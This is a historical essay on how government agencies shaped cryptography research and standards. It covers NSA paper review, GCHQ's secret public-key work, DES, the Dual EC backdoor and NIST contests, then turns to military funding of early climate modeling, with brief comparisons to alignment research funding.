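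Because the evidence was secret, the NSA's lawyer asked the group to accept provisionally, and on faith, that open research could endanger national security. No member had or sought a security clearance for the work. In May 1980 the group voted 7 to 1 to consider some system of restraint before publication. The House committee complained that, as late as September, the group lacked a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether the export rules violated freedom of speech when applied to cryptography. By 1980, according to Technology's Stories, the department had concluded that the rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. The NSA's legal position was therefore weaker than members may have realized.

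The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a trial of a voluntary system. After consulting the professional societies, the NSA would announce which topics it wanted to see and invite researchers to send it a copy of any paper on those topics when they submitted it to a journal. NSA staff would promptly return the paper with any changes, cuts or delays they wanted, and explain their reasons as far as they could. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Researchers could still publish their papers unchanged, whatever the committee advised, and were free not to send them to the NSA at all.

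Under a stricter earlier draft, the committee would have advised the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how those two cases ended. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the agency had requested only a few changes since the start, and that there had apparently been no long-term chilling effect on research. In one case the NSA helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

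Two papers out of 46 is about 4 percent, which suggests that expert reviewers with a narrow remit need not block much. But authors chose whether to take part, and those with the most sensitive results may have stayed away. The figures also leave out work that researchers avoided because they expected trouble. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee that in the journal's first three years, three articles were withheld after the NSA intervened. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had asked the NSA to comment within about two weeks. About three months later, an official asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply, but said he wanted "a decent reason".

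Hellman had once asked NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, and they would not tell him. The new system was better because it came with promises of published topics, prompt replies and an appeal.

Everyone in the Study Group except Davida accepted the plan. Hellman voted for it after Inman lobbied him privately. Davida argued in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told Congress that cheap microprocessors made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into a working encryption machine. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. That had not happened by 1996, but his first objection was sound, and Rivest's complaint about the Adleman proposal illustrated it.

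The NSA itself worried that voluntary review might not stop a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough. Because authors sent papers to the journal and the NSA at the same time, other experts might read a dangerous result before the agency could object. Hellman made a similar point about any attempt to control publication, saying researchers would "give 100 talks" before they submitted a paper. Public-key cryptography was a blockbuster, but it had become public before the review system existed. The 46 papers therefore provide little evidence of how voluntary review would handle the kind of paper the NSA feared most.

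Accounts differ on how long the arrangement lasted. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, but Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both could be right if the procedure remained in place after most of its use had ended. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites an August 1989 *New York Times* report about a paper on codes that was released despite the NSA's objections.

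### The same discovery in secret

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. James Ellis, who began the work, tells the story in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the vast quantities of secret keys they needed. Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that secure messages required a secret shared beforehand. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on a way to protect phone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper can't make out the speaker. Because the recipient knows what noise he added, he can subtract it. Ellis realized that the two parties needed no shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

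He proved in 1970 that written messages could, in principle, work the same way. Clifford Cocks supplied a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two secret prime numbers, P and Q, and announces their product, N. To encrypt a message M, the sender raises M to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder, C.

With tiny numbers we can follow the whole process. If P is 3 and Q is 5, then N is 15. Suppose the message is 7. Dividing 7¹⁵ by 15 leaves 13, so the sender transmits 13. The recipient uses the two primes to decode it:

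- Modulo 5 (that is, looking only at the remainder after division by 5), the decoding power is 3, because 3 × 3 leaves 1 when divided by Q − 1 = 4. Dividing 13³ by 5 leaves 2.
- Modulo 3, the decoding power is 1, because 5 × 1 leaves 1 when divided by P − 1 = 2. Dividing 13 by 3 leaves 1.

The only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7, the original message. An eavesdropper sees 15 and 13, and needs the primes to find the decoding powers. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but splitting the product of two hundred-digit primes is extremely hard. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which lets the recipient choose the encoding power instead of always using N.

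Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a different approach. Two people openly agree on a number x and a large number to divide by. One secretly picks a and sends the remainder of xᵃ, and the other secretly picks b and sends the remainder of xᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. Williamson wrote this up internally in August 1976, well after he had thought of it. Diffie and Hellman published essentially the same method that November.

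GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. There is no publicly known use of the discovery from before open researchers found it again, and Ellis declines to mention any applications that were not already public. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the American STU-III secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s, long after the academic work.

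Secrecy may not explain the whole delay. According to the House committee's report, public-key methods in 1980 were still slower than existing ciphers, and equipment for them was several years away from wide commercial sale. But GCHQ was working on a military problem, while academics saw a much larger market. When Inman visited California, he learned that researchers there wanted to protect the growing number of commercial computer systems, a need the NSA had not yet noticed. An agency can make a discovery years early and still miss its most useful application, and secrecy keeps the discovery from people who might notice it.

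In March 1980, Inman told Congress that the government, directly or with collaborators, had already examined every cryptographic idea that outsiders had produced. The committee replied that nobody could check this. The British GCHQ disclosure supports him on the two most important ideas. But Ellis says that the closed community had not anticipated another public-key scheme, by Merkle and Hellman. The two presented it at the Cornell symposium that Meyer had tried to stop, and it later proved weak.

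### Second thoughts, and limits

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the harm had been smaller than he feared. Foreign governments adopted the new methods slowly, so less of their traffic became unreadable than the NSA had projected. He said that if he could choose again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the damage weak civilian security can do. This is one man's recollection, and the intelligence that could confirm it is secret, but his admission is more credible because he had reason to defend his old position.

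Hellman became friends with Inman. He still thought he would have done most of what he did, including publishing, but it troubled him that he had followed his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right. He realized this after watching a documentary about scientists who kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He said his own work "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

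Wallerstein warned in 1982 that cryptography was an unusual field and that other fields might not be able to copy its arrangement. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused problems. The NSA also used cryptography and had the expertise to judge the papers.

Alignment research is already much larger and more international than cryptography research was then. The Alignment Project alone attracted hundreds of applications from around the world, and researchers in other countries would give less weight to a request from one government's security agency. Britain's AISI has technical experts who could review alignment papers. But the NSA's reviewers could compare a paper with particular codes they were using or trying to break, which made it easier to let most papers through. Without something equally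 specific to protect, a reviewer of alignment papers would have to guess how someone might misuse a result, and a cautious one could object to far more than two papers in 46.

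## Did the state make cryptography's standards and problems better or worse?

The NSA had limited success in its disputes with academics over grants and papers, but more influence on the standards that protect ordinary data. A cryptographic standard describes a method in enough detail for any company to build it into a product. Most programmers cannot judge the mathematics, so they trust whoever issued the standard. The NSA's advice made one American standard stronger in one way and weaker in another. The agency also supplied a later standard that it could probably break.

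### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department agency, invited outsiders to submit a cipher for unclassified government data. Few replied. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM offered a cipher developed from its work for a bank. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the bank wanted to protect its cash machines. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message telling a machine to pay out, and resend it repeatedly. The bureau consulted the NSA, chose IBM's cipher, and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

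DES uses a secret key to scramble a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In every round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. Without these tables, an attacker could recover the key with ordinary algebra.

IBM's team designed the tables to resist an attack that nobody had published, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages, so those bits cancel out when he compares them. He therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key, and some differences between the outputs are more likely than others. If he can guess these differences through enough rounds, he can work out the key.

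The designers limited how often such a guess could be right. For any difference between two inputs to a table, 32 pairs of inputs have that difference, and no more than 8 of them may produce the same difference between outputs. A guess about one table is thus right at most a quarter of the time. If we treat the tables as independent, guesses about ten of them will all be right less than once in a million tries.

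Researchers publishing openly began to develop the attack in the late 1980s. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their later attack on the full 16-round DES needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

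It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves for DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith writes that IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974, and credits the agency only with "technical advice". The National Research Council concluded that some changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against it. The agency did help keep the reason for the design secret. After talks with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design rules because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

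That secrecy made a strong design look suspicious. At a government workshop in 1977, specialists judged DES sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design rules. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness known only to the NSA. Coppersmith published the rules 17 years later, partly to end the speculation.

### What a 56-bit key meant

The tables offered no protection against an attacker who tried every key. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key. According to a declassified NSA history quoted by SolarSPELL, an educational library, the agency later tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

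Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible 56-bit keys. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards estimated that its existing computers would need 17,000 years to try them all. Most specialists at a workshop that year thought that someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would do the search in six months to ten years. One argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day, which would require testing about 830 billion keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would need to try every key of other lengths. On average it would find the right key in half that time.

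| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 13 billion billion years |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the suspicions about DES and published a summary of its classified study, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but had not tampered with the design. It declined to settle how long a search of all possible keys would take. It reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

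The finding has held up fairly well. Nobody has published a trapdoor in DES, and nobody publicly demonstrated a machine that could search all its keys until 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. But the government kept DES in service well past the committee's five to ten years, recertifying it in 1988 and 1993. The short key probably suited the NSA, which could afford a search machine long before most other attackers. For everyone else, it weakened security, and its only technical benefit was slightly cheaper equipment.

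By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. It then announced it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote classified hardware instead, which alarmed banks that had bought DES equipment. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 1987 that put the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of standards for unclassified data. NIST had a duty to support American business, but it still relied on the NSA for expertise.

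### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They collect a little physical randomness and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator, which keeps an internal state and updates it each time it produces a number. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later number. Computers send some of these numbers openly when they set up a secure connection, so those numbers must not reveal the state.

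Dual EC DRBG, usually shortened to Dual EC, was a generator built on two published constants, P and Q. These are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which multiplying a point by a number is easy and working backward is practically impossible. We can see the weakness more simply with powers and remainders. Let P be 10 and Q be 5, and always divide by 23:

- The generator has a secret state of 4. It outputs the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4, and takes the remainder of 10⁴, which is 18, as its next state.
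- The designer knows something that the standard does not mention: 10 is the remainder of 5³. The secret number is 3.
- The designer sees the output, 4, and raises it to the power 3. That gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is the new state.
- The next output is the remainder of 5¹⁸, which is 6. The designer can calculate this and every later output.

The trick works because (5⁴)³ equals (5³)⁴. Anyone could find the 3 by trial and error with numbers this small, but at the size Dual EC used, only someone who had chosen the constants to fit a secret number could expect to know that number. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for the real attack.

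A designer can rule this out by generating Q with a public procedure, so that nobody knows how it relates to P. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who was helping to prepare the standard, replied that one could generate Q this way, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) prints the exchange. Kelsey said a decade later that he had not caught its significance. In a draft he had asked for help from people who understood the mathematics, including "one of the NSA guys".

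In 2006, before NIST published its standard, cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, a basic fault in a random-number generator. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST had allowed six and a half weeks for public comments, and it included Dual EC in its June 2006 standard without fixing the bias. Releasing far fewer bits at each step would have fixed the bias and also closed the back door.

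In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft international standard without Dual EC. The United States alone objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC. In 2005, the International Organization for Standardization adopted a standard based on that replacement, including Dual EC.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced the possible back door in Dual EC at a conference in August 2007. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept Dual EC in the standard. Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC.

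In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC and pushed the standard on the international group. Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, and it was the default in a widely used software library from RSA Security. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

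Nobody has published the secret number, so outsiders cannot prove that the NSA kept it. But it is hard to find an innocent reason for stopping Don Johnson from discussing a safer Q. Others could exploit the weakness too. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced the company's Q with another, which let anyone who knew the matching secret number read protected traffic.

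### How NIST reviewed itself

In the fall of 2013, NIST told the public to stop using Dual EC. It removed Dual EC from the standard the following April, according to Route Fifty (2014). NIST also asked its outside advisory board to review how the agency made cryptographic standards. The board recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and each wrote a separate report.

In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology blamed procedural weaknesses and urged NIST to hire more experts, document its decisions, and use open competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014) conceded that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify the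 algorithm.

The review gives a better explanation of how NIST failed to stop Dual EC than of why the NSA proposed it. NIST had not held a formal internal investigation, and the experts' remit excluded the NSA's own procedures. According to Threatpost, Rivest thought that few users may have been harmed but that NIST's credibility had suffered considerable damage. He wanted a critical review of every other standard NIST had worked on with the NSA. If companies abroad also stopped trusting NIST's sound standards, the back door would have done the United States much more harm than one bad algorithm alone.

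### Paying outsiders to look for flaws

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure as long as its key is secret, even if the enemy learns how the cipher works. Users can quickly replace a stolen key, but a cipher that depends on a secret design becomes useless everywhere once the design leaks. DES followed this principle. The government published the whole algorithm, and Coppersmith's analysis assumes that the attacker knows it.

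The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, did not improve cryptography's standards. It encrypted phone calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher, and the government would keep a way to recover each chip's key for authorized wiretaps. Virtually every written comment that NIST received opposed the plan. NIST adopted it anyway as a voluntary standard, and it failed.

NIST chose DES's replacement differently, through a public competition. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with keys of at least 128 bits. Entrants had to publish their designs, and NIST accepted 15 of them. Rival teams and other cryptographers then attacked the candidates in papers and at public conferences. By the end of the first conference, they had found a break in Deutsche Telekom's entry. NIST cut the field to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the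 Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA also reviewed the finalists, and in 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information.

The government paid for the staff, conferences and testing but offered the winners no prize. Entrants and attackers worked for reputation, mostly while on university or company salaries. NIST therefore got far more scrutiny than it could have bought. Because the winning design was Belgian, people outside the United States also had less reason to suspect an American trick.

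NIST finished AES only four years before it published the draft containing Dual EC, so inexperience with open methods cannot explain the later failure. In the AES contest, the NSA's opinion was one of many, and NIST had to defend its choice against published attacks on all the candidates. The NSA wrote Dual EC, and none of the documents published at the time named the agency as the source.

In 2016 NIST opened a similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers large enough to break RSA and the other public-key systems in common use. NIST accepted 69 entries in the first round and picked four winners in July 2022. Earlier that year Ward Beullens of IBM had shown how to break one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. A few weeks after the selection, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Belgium broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering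 as an extra standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had been studying the idea behind SIKE for more than ten years, so surviving public attack is good evidence of security but not proof.

NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. In March 2025 it chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup, and planned to finish that standard in 2027. By October 2025 most of the web traffic that people sent through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum protection. In 2026 NIST was still working on the HQC standard and running a separate search for more digital signature methods. Its draft timetable gave users until 2035 to abandon the old systems.

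An open contest does not make the judge's decisions transparent. Bernstein, who helped design several post-quantum entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only designs. Publishing a new attack can endanger systems already in use, which is why differential cryptanalysis was kept secret.

Contests work well in cryptography partly because people can agree on what counts as a break. If someone recovers a secret key, anyone can check it and see that the design failed. Alignment researchers have fewer tests that everyone accepts, so a funder that copied the AES contest would first need to define failure.

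### Which problems cryptographers chose

NIST's contests improved the solutions to problems that NIST had chosen. But Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thinks his field has been working on the wrong problems. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), he calls it a colossal failure that ordinary people had so little privacy when Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance. He blames both academic culture and military funding.

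Rogaway's main evidence about culture is a comparison of two influential papers. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom. Messages pass through several servers, each of which removes a layer of encryption and shuffles the messages before sending them on. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise mathematical definition of secure encryption. By 2015 Chaum's paper had about 4,500 citations, and Goldwasser and Micali's had about 3,800. Rogaway took the ten most cited papers that built on each and found that no conference or journal had published papers from both groups. Work on Chaum's problem had mostly left the main cryptography conferences.

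Rogaway thinks cryptographers passed over Chaum's problem because they preferred problems that felt scientific to ones that felt political. Vagueness doesn't explain the neglect, he argues, because the field quickly embraced a problem that was harder to define, computing a joint result from several people's secret data. An NSA employee who attended a major cryptography conference in 1992 was pleased with the field's direction, writing, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

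Rogaway examined papers from CRYPTO, a leading conference, that acknowledged outside American funding. Fewer than 15 percent of those from 2000 to 2010 mentioned the Defense Department, but the share rose to 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent in 2012–2015. He argues that military money changes what scientists do, regardless of what they claim. His example is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a company compute on data it cannot read. He considers its practical value speculative. In his view, generous funding for it lets defense agencies suggest that mass data collection can be made private, and keeps talented people away from work that would hinder surveillance.

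Rogaway's dates support his argument about culture better than his argument about money. Two researchers had already noted the neglect of Chaum's problem by 1993, and Rogaway's figures show that defense money was still a small part of the total in 2010. The later surge in defense money may have kept cryptographers away from the problem, but it cannot have caused the original neglect. Like Forman's figures for physics, Rogaway's count shows who funded the research but not what the same people would have studied with other funding.

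He has more direct evidence of interference from his own career. In 1996 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving him a grant, but the program manager refused and told him about the attempt. The episode suggests a civilian funder can protect researchers from a security agency, as one did in the disputes around 1980.

Some readers doubted that cryptography was to blame. *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the possibility that computer security had failed instead, or that companies had ignored good research, though its author tends to agree with Rogaway. A commenter objected that academics had produced little that companies could use.

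Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, is a harder case for Rogaway, because the Navy, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the State Department all helped fund it. He replies that large bureaucracies have conflicting aims, and that some officials supported Tor while others wanted to subvert it. This is true, but it means military money does not always push research in one direction.

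Privacy has also improved since he wrote. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) describes encrypted internet connections as the norm and reports rapid growth in end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. These tools hide what people write but often not whom they write to, so they leave much of Chaum's problem unsolved.

Rogaway urges cryptographers to think twice before they accept military money. Henry Baker, quoted in Carboni's *Non-DoD crypto funding* (2015), pointed out that this is easier for a professor with tenure and asked where a young researcher would find other funding. Rogaway says on his page *Current Funding* that he has never had Defense Department funding, and he thanks Intel and Cisco for their support. But he believes that most companies do not want progress on privacy, so a researcher who followed his advice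 might have only the National Science Foundation to turn to.

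## How did military money shape climate modeling?

Unlike Rogaway, the scientists who built the first climate models readily took military money, and some early global warming science came from research the US military had funded for other reasons. Climate researchers mostly got the money with few restrictions on publishing, so its effects are easier to separate from those of secrecy than in cryptography, where the NSA's money and secrecy arrived at about the same time.

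A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and gives each cell a temperature, pressure, wind and amount of moisture. The computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell will change over a short time, given the sunlight it receives and the air in the cells around it, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Weather forecasters do the same starting from a particular day's measurements, but small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Climate modelers want the average weather instead, so they fix the conditions that shape it, such as the mountains, the sunlight and the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), run the model for a long simulated period and average the results. If they then double the CO2 and run the model again, the difference between the two averages is the model's estimate of the change in climate.

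### The Navy, the Air Force and the hope of weather control

In the first half of the twentieth century, hardly anyone paid for research on climate change, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), by the historian of physics Spencer Weart. The engineer G. S. Callendar did the most important greenhouse research of the period in his spare time. The US Weather Bureau employed a few climatologists, mainly to compile averages.

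In 1945 the Navy decided to fund basic research, and the other services soon followed. Radar and the atomic bomb had persuaded some officers that they would need scientists in the next emergency, though they could not predict which ones. Officers also wanted to understand every environment their forces operated in, from the ocean depths to the top of the atmosphere, so they paid for almost every kind of earth science. Into the 1960s, many papers that later mattered to climate science carried a footnote acknowledging the Office of Naval Research (ONR).

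Meteorology did especially well. John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician who simulated nuclear explosions on early computers, realized that he could calculate the movement of air in a similar way. He assembled a group of meteorologists with grants from the Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force. In 1950 they ran their first forecasts on ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers. Their grid had 270 points across North America, about 700 kilometers apart, and each step covered three hours, so a one-day forecast took eight rounds of calculation. According to the American Institute of Physics, printing and sorting punched cards was so slow that the forecast took about 24 hours to produce, roughly as long as the period it covered.

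*A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000) reports that von Neumann also hoped modeling would lead to weather control, which the United States might use as a weapon by causing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests. He told the ONR that a model of the whole atmosphere might someday show how to change a region's climate deliberately. This was mutual orientation, since he was giving his sponsors a new military reason to fund what he wanted to build. The promise of a weapon may not have been decisive, because the Navy had reason enough to want better forecasts.

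In 1955 Norman Phillips, a member of von Neumann's group, completed the first working model of the general circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds that carries heat from the tropics toward the poles. The model had only two layers of air and ran on a computer with five kilobytes of memory, but it produced a plausible jet stream. Von Neumann used this success to win government money for a permanent modeling group, which the civilian Weather Bureau opened the same year under Joseph Smagorinsky.

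None of these people was trying to predict global warming. Smagorinsky recalled in an interview (Weart, *Joseph Smagorinsky*, 1989) that the question came up in the mid-1960s on a National Research Council committee about weather modification, when an NSF official asked what anyone knew about the effect of CO2. Smagorinsky took the question to his colleague Syukuro Manabe, who modeled a single column of air and doubled its CO2. The air near the ground warmed and the stratosphere cooled. Smagorinsky considered this the first definitive calculation of its kind. The hope of controlling the weather had come to little, but it had helped fund the first models and had brought Smagorinsky together with the official who asked about CO2.

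### Gilbert Plass's sideline

CO2 warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, the invisible heat that the ground gives off. Heat-seeking missiles find their targets by the same kind of radiation, so the military wanted to know how it passes through air. The physicist Gilbert Plass worked on the theory of infrared absorption at Johns Hopkins University, alongside a group funded by the Office of Naval Research that was measuring how pressure and temperature affect it.

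Plass read widely outside his subject and came across a discredited theory that changes in CO2 had caused the ice ages. He began to study how CO2 absorbs radiation, as a sideline close to his regular work. He continued the work on a computer at the University of Michigan, again with ONR money, then moved to the Lockheed aircraft company. There he calculated for weapons designers how radiation travels through the atmosphere, and he wrote up his greenhouse results in the evenings. Weart considers those results crucial in reviving the greenhouse theory.

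Weart describes several other projects that helped climate science in this accidental way.

| What the military paid for | Why it wanted this | What climate scientists gained |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of infrared absorption | heat-seeking missiles | Plass's calculations for CO2 |
| Studies of deep ocean currents | disposal of radioactive waste at sea | evidence of how much CO2 the oceans can absorb |
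| Support for Antarctic stations | practice in case of a war there | a clean place to measure CO2 |
| Computer models of weather | forecasts, and perhaps weather control | the first general circulation models |

He concludes that by the end of the 1950s the military had "bought an answer to a question it had never thought to ask." He also thinks that without Cold War money, many areas of apparently pure science would have advanced far more slowly or not at all.

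The individual cases support him, but a historian who works backward from what we now know about warming will mostly find the projects in which the money happened to help. Pentagon officers saw no reason to pay for research on the global effects of CO2, because they expected any change to take centuries. Radiocarbon dating, which later helped scientists reconstruct past climates, relied on military money but also on university salaries, foundations interested in archaeology and companies that made radiation instruments.

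Plass could answer a question the Navy had not asked because his funding left him with computer access and time to pursue ideas from his reading, and because he was free to publish. An alignment researcher on a defense contract would need similar freedom, which a contract that specified every deliverable would probably not provide.

### Civilian money and what it missed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the US government responded with more funding for all the sciences. By 1959 the NSF's budget was more than ten times its 1950 starting level. Military officers were losing interest in basic science, and during the 1960s Congress decided that the armed forces should fund only research that met their immediate needs. The NSF took over funding much of the basic research on climate.

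In 1960 Congress established the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), with NSF money and 14 member universities. The idea came from physicists, who already shared particle accelerators in this way. Computer modelers had helped to set up NCAR, and their work had its own budget line from the start. They could therefore plan long projects without first persuading the military that the results would be useful. NCAR's scientists began building a global model in 1964.

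Federal funding for meteorology rose sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967, or about 22 percent a year. For the next two decades, it barely kept ahead of inflation.

The military kept funding meteorology. Caplan (1973), in *Weather Modification and War*, estimated that the Defense Department and NASA together paid for more than 60 percent of federal research in the field. NASA is a civilian agency, so the military's own share was smaller. Caplan, a meteorologist and antiwar activist, also reported that after Congress required defense research to have a direct military purpose, a Defense Department office changed the titles, and sometimes the descriptions, of approved projects at Stanford to make them fit. Oceanographers had joked about painting their projects blue for the Navy, but in this case the funder relabeled the projects itself.

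Even with more civilian money, no agency was responsible for climate. In the mid-1960s the government spent roughly $50 million a year on meteorological research, and only a few percent of that, perhaps $1 million to $3 million, went to climate change. By the early 1970s the NSF was spending almost as much on weather modification, mainly rainmaking, as on all other atmospheric science. The military had financed most of the early cloud-seeding experiments, but rainmaking remained a priority under a civilian funder because farmers and politicians wanted rain too.

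Long-term monitoring fared badly under both. Charles David Keeling's measurements, which showed CO2 rising year after year, began with temporary money from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign in 1957 and 1958. By 1963 their funding was under threat. In 1970 the government combined its weather and ocean programs into the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but added no new money. Engineers designed NOAA's weather instruments mainly for daily forecasts, not for consistent records over decades.

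A monitoring record is of little use in its first few years, and nobody can fill gaps in it later. Few funders are patient enough to support one. Weart writes that when a scientist briefed an official on a 1979 report about global warming and said that problems might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

### Nile Blue

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, called ARPA until 1972, ran a climate program under the code name Nile Blue. Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who wrote a history of the agency, traces the program to March 23, 1971, when the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions to test whether bombs could dig a canal. The canal was part of a plan to divert north-flowing rivers to dry farmland in the south. Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director, worried that changing the flow of water into the Arctic Ocean might alter the world's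 climate. In Weinberger's account, he decided the agency needed a program to model the effects.

The program was already running when the explosions took place, so they cannot have started it. Rapp (1970), in *Climate Modification and National Security*, told a meteorology conference in September 1970 that climate work at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with many military contracts, had been under way for about a year. RAND (1977) dates its climate project to 1969–1975. According to Ridgeway (1972), in *Now its geophysical warfare*, Lukasik himself told a Senate committee that Nile Blue began in fiscal 1970, which ended nine months before the explosions. Rapp did mention serious talk of changing the course of rivers, so Lukasik, who was 87 when Weinberger interviewed him, may have remembered the worry correctly but attached it to the wrong event.

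John Perry, an Air Force meteorologist, took over DARPA's Nile Blue climate modeling program in 1971. The program was highly classified, apparently because of its connection with Soviet nuclear tests. Perry argued that DARPA could keep quiet about the tests and still do the modeling openly. He thought secrecy would make it harder to work with academic scientists during the Vietnam War. It had also encouraged rumors that DARPA was trying to alter the weather. A State Department arms control official with top-secret clearances once came to find out what Perry was hiding, and was disappointed to learn that he wasn't hiding anything.

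Perry won the argument, and DARPA declassified the program. The secrecy had probably hidden the program's purpose more than its science. Rapp had already described RAND's nine climate projects in public. *A Documentation of the Mintz-Arakawa Two-Level Atmospheric General Circulation Model*, published by Gates, Batten and colleagues in 1971, contained the complete code of the model that RAND used. Two scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed the original version.

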